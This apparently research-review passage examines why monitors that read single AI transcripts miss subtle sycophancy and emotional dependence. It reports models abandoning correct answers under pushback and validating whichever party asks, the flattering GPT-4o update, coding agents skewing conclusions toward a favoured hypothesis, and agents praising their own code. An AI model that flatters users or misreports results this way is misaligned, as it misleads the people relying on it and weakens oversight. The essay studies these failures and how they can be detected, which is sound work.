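Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, mapped the first 103 papers produced by an autonomous research system called FARS, placing papers with similar content close together. Later papers increasingly appeared in areas of the map that earlier ones had left almost empty, so the system's topics seem to have spread out over time.

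However, a wide spread of topics doesn't mean the topics are good. Pal and Mueller compared the papers only with one another, so a topic that was new for FARS could be familiar to everyone else. An automated reviewer gave about three quarters of the papers similar, middling scores. Common criticisms of the weaker papers included poor comparisons with existing methods and missing references to related work.

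FARS also chose its own topics, so its papers don't show what happens to people who take suggestions from a model. In Kirgis and colleagues' evaluation, both agents began with hypotheses much like the human authors' own early ideas. If agents usually suggest what an expert would think of first, groups that rely on them for ideas may end up working on the same things, though two projects are far too few to establish that.

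A group could apply Pal and Mueller's method to its own project proposals and compare those from before and after it adopted AI. It would also need to compare its proposals with those of other groups, because a whole field can converge while each group's range stays the same. A narrower range isn't always a bad sign, because the group may have found a promising question to concentrate on.

### Could delegation improve judgement?

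People who delegate routine work may have more time to think about what is worth doing. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports on a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. About 37% of the answers described work previously out of the developers' reach, and the study describes one path on which their judgement grows along with the AI's skill. Some Anthropic staff also said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn.

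Faster experiments could improve research taste, because people need feedback to develop it. A researcher who tests thirty hunches a year instead of ten has three times as many chances to find out which kinds of hunch are right. But she benefits fully only if she has the hunch herself and commits to it before she sees the agent's result. She may learn very little from all thirty if the agent proposes the ideas, runs the tests and explains the outcomes, or if it tends to agree with whatever she already believes.

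Interviews with junior developers give mixed evidence about how AI affects learning. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), 12 of 13 accounts describe developers now asking AI routine questions, such as which commands to use, and asking senior colleagues about conventions, business rules and overall design. These latter questions call for judgement, so conversations with experienced people may have become more valuable. But most of the developers said that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error. A senior engineer at Anthropic said that junior staff came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster.

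The two possibilities lead to different results when people work without AI. If delegation frees time for judgement, researchers should judge at least as well on their own as they did before. If it weakens their judgement, they should do worse on their own, though their work with the agent may look as good as ever. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, points out that two programmers can produce the same work with AI when only one has the underlying skill. Its results are consistent with the idea that contests that prohibit AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it.

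Researchers could also test their judgement by writing down, without AI, whether they expect an important experiment to work. The results arrive in days or weeks. By the formula, detecting a fall in correct predictions from 70% to 60% takes 353 predictions from each period, the same number as for the decline in successful projects. But twenty researchers who each make one prediction a week would produce that many in about 18 weeks. In practice the group would need more, because predictions by the same person aren't independent.

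The group would also have to rule out other explanations for a fall in accuracy. If agents take over the easy experiments, the remaining ones will be harder to predict, and accuracy will fall even if everyone's judgement hasn't changed. In a fairer test, the group would assign similar projects at random, so that researchers delegate most decisions on some and make the decisions themselves on others. Afterwards, everyone would predict the results of the same new experiments.

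Predictions show whether people know what to believe. To test whether its researchers can also recognise a question worth asking, the group could take papers that outside experts have already judged and mix them into the agents' work that the researchers review. If delegation is weakening this ability, the researchers should gradually accept more of the papers that the experts rejected. The group would need to start before it delegates most of its decisions, so that it has earlier results to compare against.

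## Why is subtle sycophancy hard to see in a transcript?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a person at the expense of accuracy or that person's interests, as when an agent agrees with every hunch a researcher has. Blatant flattery is easy to spot, but a monitor has much more trouble with a reply that is only slightly too kind, because a kind reply is often the right one.

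### Facts, work and conduct

A model can abandon a correct answer because the user disagrees. Suppose someone asks which date falls 30 days after 15 January, and the model correctly says 14 February. The user insists that it is the 15th, and the model apologises and agrees. All the evidence is in the transcript, so a monitor that recounts the days can catch the mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests in which models dropped a correct answer in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed.

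A model can also praise weak work, such as a business plan that leaves out rent. To catch this, the monitor has to judge the plan itself, which can be as hard as recognising a misleading answer.

Social sycophancy is excessive validation of a person's conduct, feelings or self-image. In an example from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a user thinks they did something wrong, and the model tells them they did what was right for them. This reply flatters the user while contradicting them, so a monitor that checks only for agreement would miss the flattery.

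A model may be prone to one form of sycophancy and fairly resistant to another, so *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests separately for dropping correct answers, echoing opinions and protecting the user's self-image. Klem and Peters (2026) report in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of several models on a test of factual agreement but the least on a test of social sycophancy.

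### Two sides of the same quarrel

A 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to get angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and the chatbot says the teenager wasn't at fault. In another conversation, the mother asks whether it was wrong to take a much-needed night out with colleagues, and the chatbot says she wasn't at fault either. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they show that the chatbot sides with whoever is asking.

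Klem and Peters tested four models on 1,000 pairs like this one. The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on who was at fault. In each pair, the members had sided with the original poster, and the second version told the story from the other party's side. The models had to give a bare verdict. The table shows how often they cleared both parties:

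| Model | Through the programming interface | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

These figures date from spring 2026, and developers have released newer models since. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the programming interface, so a developer that tests only through the interface could badly underestimate the sycophancy the public encounters. The study can't show why, but the apps' added instructions to be warm are one possible cause.

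Bare verdicts are also cruder than a real conversation, in which a model could explain how the other person might see things. A model that cleared everybody would score 100% simply by being lenient, though the person at fault would get the same false reassurance.

The researchers could see the contradiction because they had both versions. A monitor that reads the mother's conversation normally has only hers. If she had promised to cook and doesn't mention it, neither the chatbot nor the monitor can detect the omission. Cheng and colleagues argue more generally that users and developers find it hard to assess social sycophancy in a single query because personal questions have no agreed correct answer. They found that sycophantic replies mention the other person less often, but many good replies don't mention the other person either.

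A conversation can be sycophantic even if every statement in it is true. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8-10-12, which obeys the real rule but also fits the wrong guess. Of the people who got examples made of random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, only 5.9% did, about the same as with a version told to confirm people's guesses (8.4%).

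Some probability theory explains why such examples don't help. Let p(h) be a person's belief in a hypothesis h before seeing an example d. Suppose the person picks a guess in proportion to these beliefs, and the chatbot picks an example that fits the guess. Overall, each example then turns up with exactly the probability p(d) that the person expected, so their average belief afterwards is:

Σ p(d) × [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] = p(h)

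Summing over all possible examples gives the belief people started with. On average, they get no closer to the truth, but each person sees one confirmation after another and becomes surer of their own guess.

Agreement can't fully explain the experiment's results, though, because people whose chatbot deliberately contradicted their guesses found the rule only 14.1% of the time. The comparison with random numbers was also exploratory. Even so, a monitor that checked each example against the rule would have found nothing wrong.

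### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is sometimes blatant enough for the public to notice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

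OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the data is useful, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weights of two rewards can reverse which reply training encourages. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest reply 7 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs reward gives them 5 and 8. If the thumbs reward counts for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 6.6 to 6.4. If it counts for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher by the same margin.

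Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. The company decided that the users' reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

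Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, finds the decision to release understandable. AI researchers spend their careers improving measured scores, and holding back a release on a feeling goes against that training. With so many favourable measurements, it is easy to assume they cover everything important.

But the A/B test wasn't an independent check, because it counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. So a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on the test.

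The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen the problem in early usage and feedback, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Public use had exposed within days a fault that every check before release had missed. That is an argument for wide release, but this fault was extreme, and a milder one might not have caused an outcry. OpenAI's own testers came closest to catching it before release.

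Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule those testers. OpenAI has since promised to let testers' impressions block a release. It also added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and planned an early test that users could join to give feedback. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

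Neither statement mentions a trajectory monitor. If OpenAI had set one up to count flattering replies, it might well have shown a jump on the first day, because the change was large and affected many conversations.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

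They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The Decoder describes one of these conversations, in which the sycophantic chatbot defended the user's decision not to invite a sibling, while the other version asked the user to consider the sibling's point of view.

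| Effect of the sycophantic reply compared with the critical one | Imagined quarrel, first experiment | Imagined quarrel, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who got criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got affirmation. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. They also rated the two kinds of reply as about equally objective, according to Fortune (2026), and users who can't tell that a reply is biased won't report it.

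The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more conciliatory. They also measured only what people intended straight after a conversation, so nobody knows how many went on to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds a neutral comparison and also finds harm.

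However, ordinary AI advice may help people even if it is somewhat sycophantic. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, they got no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than no chat did. The more sycophantic version reduced this benefit but didn't detectably push people further apart than no chat did. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

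This is probably because even a biased chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. That should help more with an investment than with a quarrel, where the most important missing information may be the other person's version of events.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical chatbot with an unusually flattering one, whereas Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) may explain both results. As validation increased across five levels, people's trust rose at first and then fell. If this pattern holds more widely, moderate sycophancy gets the best ratings, and users' feedback turns negative only when a model is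 excessively sycophantic.

### Agreement at work

An AI company's staff ask their agents whether a hypothesis holds, whether a draft is good and whether a plan will work. A sycophantic answer to any of these questions could waste months of research.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each analysed the same data 20 times under each set of instructions:

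| Instructions | Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex: runs that supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Agent told that it believes the hypothesis | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Agent told to select results that favour the hypothesis | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made no clear difference. Explicitly telling Claude Code to favour the hypothesis changed nearly all of its conclusions but hardly changed its statistical estimates. Under neutral instructions, half of its conclusions quoted a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Only two did so when it was told to favour the hypothesis.

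Strictly speaking, this is obedience rather than sycophancy, because the stated belief was part of the agent's assigned role rather than a colleague's opinion. A researcher who only sounds hopeful might have a smaller effect, or none. As with the clinic's six comparisons, a monitor could catch the problem by checking the conclusion against the estimates in the trajectory.

Inflated reviews are better documented. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) looked for phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in reviews of papers for ICLR, a machine learning conference. They appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), reviews written entirely by language models gave higher scores than people did at every level of quality. Their scores also barely rose as the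 papers got better, which makes them less useful for ranking papers than scores that are all inflated by the same amount.

Newer models may do better. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions. Gemini was generous, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones much as the human reviewers did, and were harsher on the best papers. The models weren't replying to the researchers who wrote the papers, so these studies measure leniency and don't show what happens when a researcher asks an agent about her own draft.

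An agent's silence about a flawed plan is even harder to detect, because a missing warning leaves no text to flag. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collects users' complaints about agents. One user asked an assistant to review its own code in the same chat, and the review "came back glowing". Another told an agent that its analysis underestimated a trend, and complained that it neither defended the analysis nor asked for the user's evidence. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) treats excessive compliance with requests to restructure code as the coding agent's version of sycophancy. It notes that existing benchmarks mostly reward solving the problem and don't reward leaving code alone.

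*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that a sycophantic assistant misled novices who were trying to fix machine learning code. But the assistant was told never to correct the user, so it was probably far worse than a normal product.

There is little direct evidence about AI developers' own staff, and none of these studies measures how often a company's agents agree too readily with its researchers. Some of this almost certainly happens, because the staff use closely related models and ask for the same kinds of judgement. It may happen less than in consumer apps, because internal tools may lack the apps' instructions to be warm. Experts can also challenge a weak answer, though they have little reason to do so if the answer pleases them.

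### Would a dedicated classifier solve the problem?

A developer could give a language model a definition of sycophancy and have it classify every reply. Researchers test such classifiers by comparing their judgements with people's. Simple agreement can mislead, since two judges who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

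A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Published results vary widely:

| Study | What the classifier judged | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Breaches of a specific rule for each item | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) | Whether the reply suggests the user did wrong | 81.5% | 0.63 |
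| *PersistBench* (2026) | Sycophancy when the model remembers facts about the user | 78.0% | 0.54 |
| Klem and Peters | Softened criticism | 73.0% | 0.38 |
| Klem and Peters | Validation | 70.9% | 0.35 |
| Klem and Peters | Acceptance of the user's framing | 63.9% | 0.29 |

The best of these classifiers agree with people nearly as well as people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the kappa between people was 0.76. Specific questions seem to improve agreement. It is fairly clear from the text whether a reply suggests that the user did wrong, but whether it should have questioned the user's whole account is a matter of opinion.

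The figures for framing show what a low kappa means in practice. In the 83 replies on which Klem and Peters' two human judges agreed, the classifier flagged 43 and the people only 19 of those. It also missed 6 that the people had marked. That works out to a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 59%. If only 5% of replies had the problem, about 9% of the flags would be right. (The comparison between the two sides of a quarrel doesn't have this weakness, because it didn't use a classifier.)

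Other classifiers miss too many sycophantic replies. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested AI tutors with two language models as judges. The judges disagreed on 530 replies. The researchers reviewed these themselves and classed 520 as sycophantic, so the judge that let the reply pass was usually wrong. Many of these replies mixed reassurance and partial concessions with some correction, which is typical of subtle sycophancy.

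Reading the chain of thought may not settle such cases. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) finds that reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. The chain of thought may contain a respectable argument for the user's view and no admission of sycophancy.

Classifiers are more useful for comparing models than for judging single replies. Automated ratings in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reliably separated chatbots that researchers had made very sycophantic from ones they had made less sycophantic. In Yu and Rau's study, language models put the five levels of validation in the right order but used the rating scale differently from people. An inconsistent scale makes it hard to choose a threshold for flagging replies, but it matters less when checking whether a new version of a model is more flattering than the last, provided the classifier makes the same errors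 on both.

Even a classifier that always agreed with human readers would miss the mother's promise to cook, because those readers also see only her account. A monitor could rewrite the story from the teenager's side, give it to the same chatbot and check whether the verdict changes. This would reveal a chatbot that sides with whoever is asking, but it wouldn't reveal the promise.

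## How does emotional dependence escape a monitor that reads one conversation at a time?

Emotional dependence is reliance on an AI system for emotional support that displaces other relationships or impairs a person's functioning without the system. The harm is a change in the person over weeks or months, and every reply along the way can be kind and accurate. A transcript may therefore contain nothing as definite as flattery.

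Suppose a woman moves to a new city and starts talking to an assistant in the evenings. In the first week she tells it about her new job. By the fifth week she is turning down colleagues' invitations to stay home and talk to it, and by the tenth she is often awake until two. One night the service goes down for three hours, and she can't settle to anything else.

A monitor that reads these conversations one at a time finds a patient assistant and a woman talking about films and her sister's wedding. The invitations appear only if she mentions them. The timestamps show that she was up late, but a single conversation can't show whether she often is. The clearest sign of dependence came during the outage, when there was no conversation to read.

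### Heavy use and helpful support

Neither long hours nor emotional conversations are enough to show that someone is dependent on an AI assistant. A novelist may work with one for six hours a day and not miss it on holiday. A widower may talk to one every night for two months, sleep better for it and start seeing his friends again. Someone else may use one for only twenty minutes a day but be unable to make a decision without consulting it.

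In a survey of 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship.

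Some of this use helps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In a six-week study, students who had a wellness companion reported better well-being than those who didn't. But daily texting with a companion reduced loneliness less than daily texting with another person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

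A monitor that flagged every lonely person who found comfort in a chatbot would flag many people the chatbot was helping. To detect dependence, it would need information about what the conversations were replacing and how the person managed without them.

### One week of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group conducted the largest published search for related harms. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as a person having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acting against their own values.

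A transcript seldom shows any of this directly, just as the man's message to his brother didn't show the quarrel that followed. So the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead to such an outcome. They compare this to a doctor's influence over a patient, which creates a potential for harm even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

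A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of potential. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. If the potential was at least moderate, Opus looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. Finally, it wrote short descriptions of the conversations, which software grouped so that the researchers could study common patterns without reading anyone's chats.

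| What Opus looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that someone's beliefs had been distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that someone had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

These shares are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day in the first row and 300,000 in the second. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. This difference matters for a company whose only users are its engineers.

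The table's ratings for reliance and attachment come closer to measuring emotional dependence than those for vulnerability and false beliefs, though none of its figures measures it. People are often already vulnerable when a conversation begins, and a false belief can arise in a single evening. In the conversations rated severe for reliance, people asked whether to shower or eat first, worried about running out of messages, and dismissed therapy or family as no help. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person's other sources of support had collapsed.

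The classifier could recognise these cases because people described their own condition. It would probably give a rating of "none" every night to the woman who talks about films and her sister's wedding.

### How far to trust the counts

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. People may act on bad advice without realising it, or may never return to tell the assistant what happened. Most people whose beliefs showed signs of distortion still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. The screening step also discarded about one in ten of the conversations it should have kept.

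False alarms raise the reported rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about the same as the reported rate of distorted beliefs. There are good reasons to expect an undercount, but the true rates could still be lower than the reported ones.

The published accuracy check doesn't settle this. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated everything "mild" would meet it on all but the severe conversations, which matter most. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

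They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when people seemed to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, often because they were already expressing regret. A company that relied on ratings to find these harms would therefore miss most of them until users regretted what they had done.

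Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude or its users may have changed, or the rise may only reflect a change in who was leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause.

### Counting people instead of conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year, gives estimates for the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

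| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (any sign, including implicit ones) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

The same person can appear in more than one row. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

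To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. The description of emotional reliance covers signs of an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially and that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't publish the error rates. Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether the model's replies were desirable, which doesn't measure how accurately OpenAI identified attached users.

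OpenAI's percentages can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because one company counted people and the other counted conversations. Suppose someone has 40 conversations with an assistant in a week and says in only one that she can't cope without it. A count of people would include her as a case, but a count of conversations would record 39 of her 40 as having nothing wrong.

The same post estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%. This change in the model's behaviour may well have helped, but a person can remain just as dependent on an assistant that keeps suggesting she call a friend.

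### What OpenAI and MIT found

By late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had begun to study ChatGPT users as well as their transcripts. OpenAI had never before examined its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

In one part of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT data to compare very heavy users of its voice mode with a random sample of other voice users. They ran 25 automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for things like loneliness, pet names and requests for support, and collected 4,076 survey responses. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy users also reported more signs of dependence.

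The survey's respondents were volunteers, which could bias its results. The classifiers were also more likely to flag long conversations by mistake, because a conversation counted as emotional if any part of it triggered a classifier. Phang and colleagues present the results as a description of general patterns rather than an accurate judgement of each conversation.

The other part was a randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, in which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal subjects, non-personal subjects or a free choice of subject. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, meaning compulsive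 use with bad consequences. The questions about dependence covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it.

On average, people were slightly less lonely after the four weeks but also spent less time with others. The trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in it used ChatGPT and the time of year could have had the same effect. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. But people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

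The most important result for a monitor is how dependence varied with the subject of conversation. People assigned to discuss personal subjects became less dependent on average than those who could choose any subject, though slightly lonelier. Among heavy users, non-personal subjects were associated with more dependence. Non-personal conversations typically involved advice, explanations and brainstorming, with little emotion on either side. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot to make decisions for them, but they don't know whether this explains the result.

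If the pattern holds up, a monitor that flags expressions of affection and loneliness would flag the wrong conversations. Someone who asks twenty practical questions a day may be more dependent than someone who talks about her grief. The evidence is still limited, since dependence was low in this trial (averaging 1.45 on a 1-to-5 scale after the first week) and some of the researchers were OpenAI employees.

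### Longer trials and a year of follow-up

Kirk and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector. This is a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. They randomly assigned each of the 2,028 adults in their survey one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the conversations were meant to be about personal matters and the rest about British politics.

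At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, yet people with warmer versions felt more attached and were more interested in using AI for companionship in future. The strongest effects came from a moderately warm version, not the warmest.

For 23% of participants, attachment rose over the month while enjoyment fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early signal of dependence. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would show any given combination if the two scores rose and fell at random. Comparing groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version rather than a cold one. With warm versions and personal conversations together, it was one more for every 11.

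The warmer versions produced no measurable benefit or harm to mental health. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once. Emotional health seems to have improved slightly among people who discussed politics and stayed the same among those who discussed personal matters.

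Friendships may take longer than a month to fade. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

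The estimated effect is far too small to notice in any one person. Someone one standard deviation higher in intensity of chatbot use was 0.17 standard deviations lower in time spent with people, and each standard deviation less of that time went with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of 0.024 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues describe lost contact as the main explanation for the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. But their estimate of the part that lost contact doesn't explain is larger, at 0.06, and narrowly missed statistical significance.

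The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside well-being, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends before turning to chatbots. Almost two thirds of the original participants also dropped out, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. The study could adjust only for known differences between those who stayed and those who left.

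Even so, the study followed people long enough to see their habits change. Of the 331 still using the chatbots, 173 had described them partly as companions in the first survey, and 217 did so a year later. A monitor reading only one of their conversations could not have detected this change.

### When access ends

People may not know how attached they are to a chatbot until they lose it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The protests showed that some people were really attached to the model, but not how common or harmful the attachment was, because people who protest aren't a random sample and some simply preferred the way GPT-4o wrote.

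Kirk and colleagues' trial is more systematic evidence, because all of its participants knew when their daily access would end. Each week they rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. The ratings rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. Their sadness ratings averaged 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 among those who left without a goodbye.

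Some of those goodbyes were just good manners, since people in the separate group also said goodbye after a single conversation. But the odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations. The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

Attachment sometimes shows before a model is withdrawn. In November 2024, nine months before GPT-4o was withdrawn, OpenAI asked users in a survey how they felt about changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality. Both heavy and ordinary users were sensitive to such changes, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. The worries about message limits in Sharma and colleagues' data are a similar sign, and users expressed them in their conversations. A monitor could look for such worries, but it would find only the people who put them into words.

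### What a classifier can establish

These studies are also good evidence for automated analysis. The classifiers examined 3 million conversations, too many for people to read, without exposing them to human readers. Phang and colleagues found that the classifiers' results correlated with what users said about themselves in the survey. So a company can find out at a reasonable cost whether emotional conversations are becoming more common, or which groups have most of them.

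An automated system can also link a user's conversations. Phang and colleagues linked the classifiers' labels to user accounts and followed about 6,000 heavy voice users for three months, without storing what anyone had said. A monitor built this way could detect that the woman's conversations were getting longer and later.

OpenAI has since begun to carry some information from one conversation to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which a model writes and ChatGPT uses if a serious concern arises later. In tests on difficult cases spread over several conversations, safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes don't cover emotional dependence, though, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, which suits a crisis better than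 a habit that takes a year to form. The post also gives no new estimate of how many users are emotionally attached.

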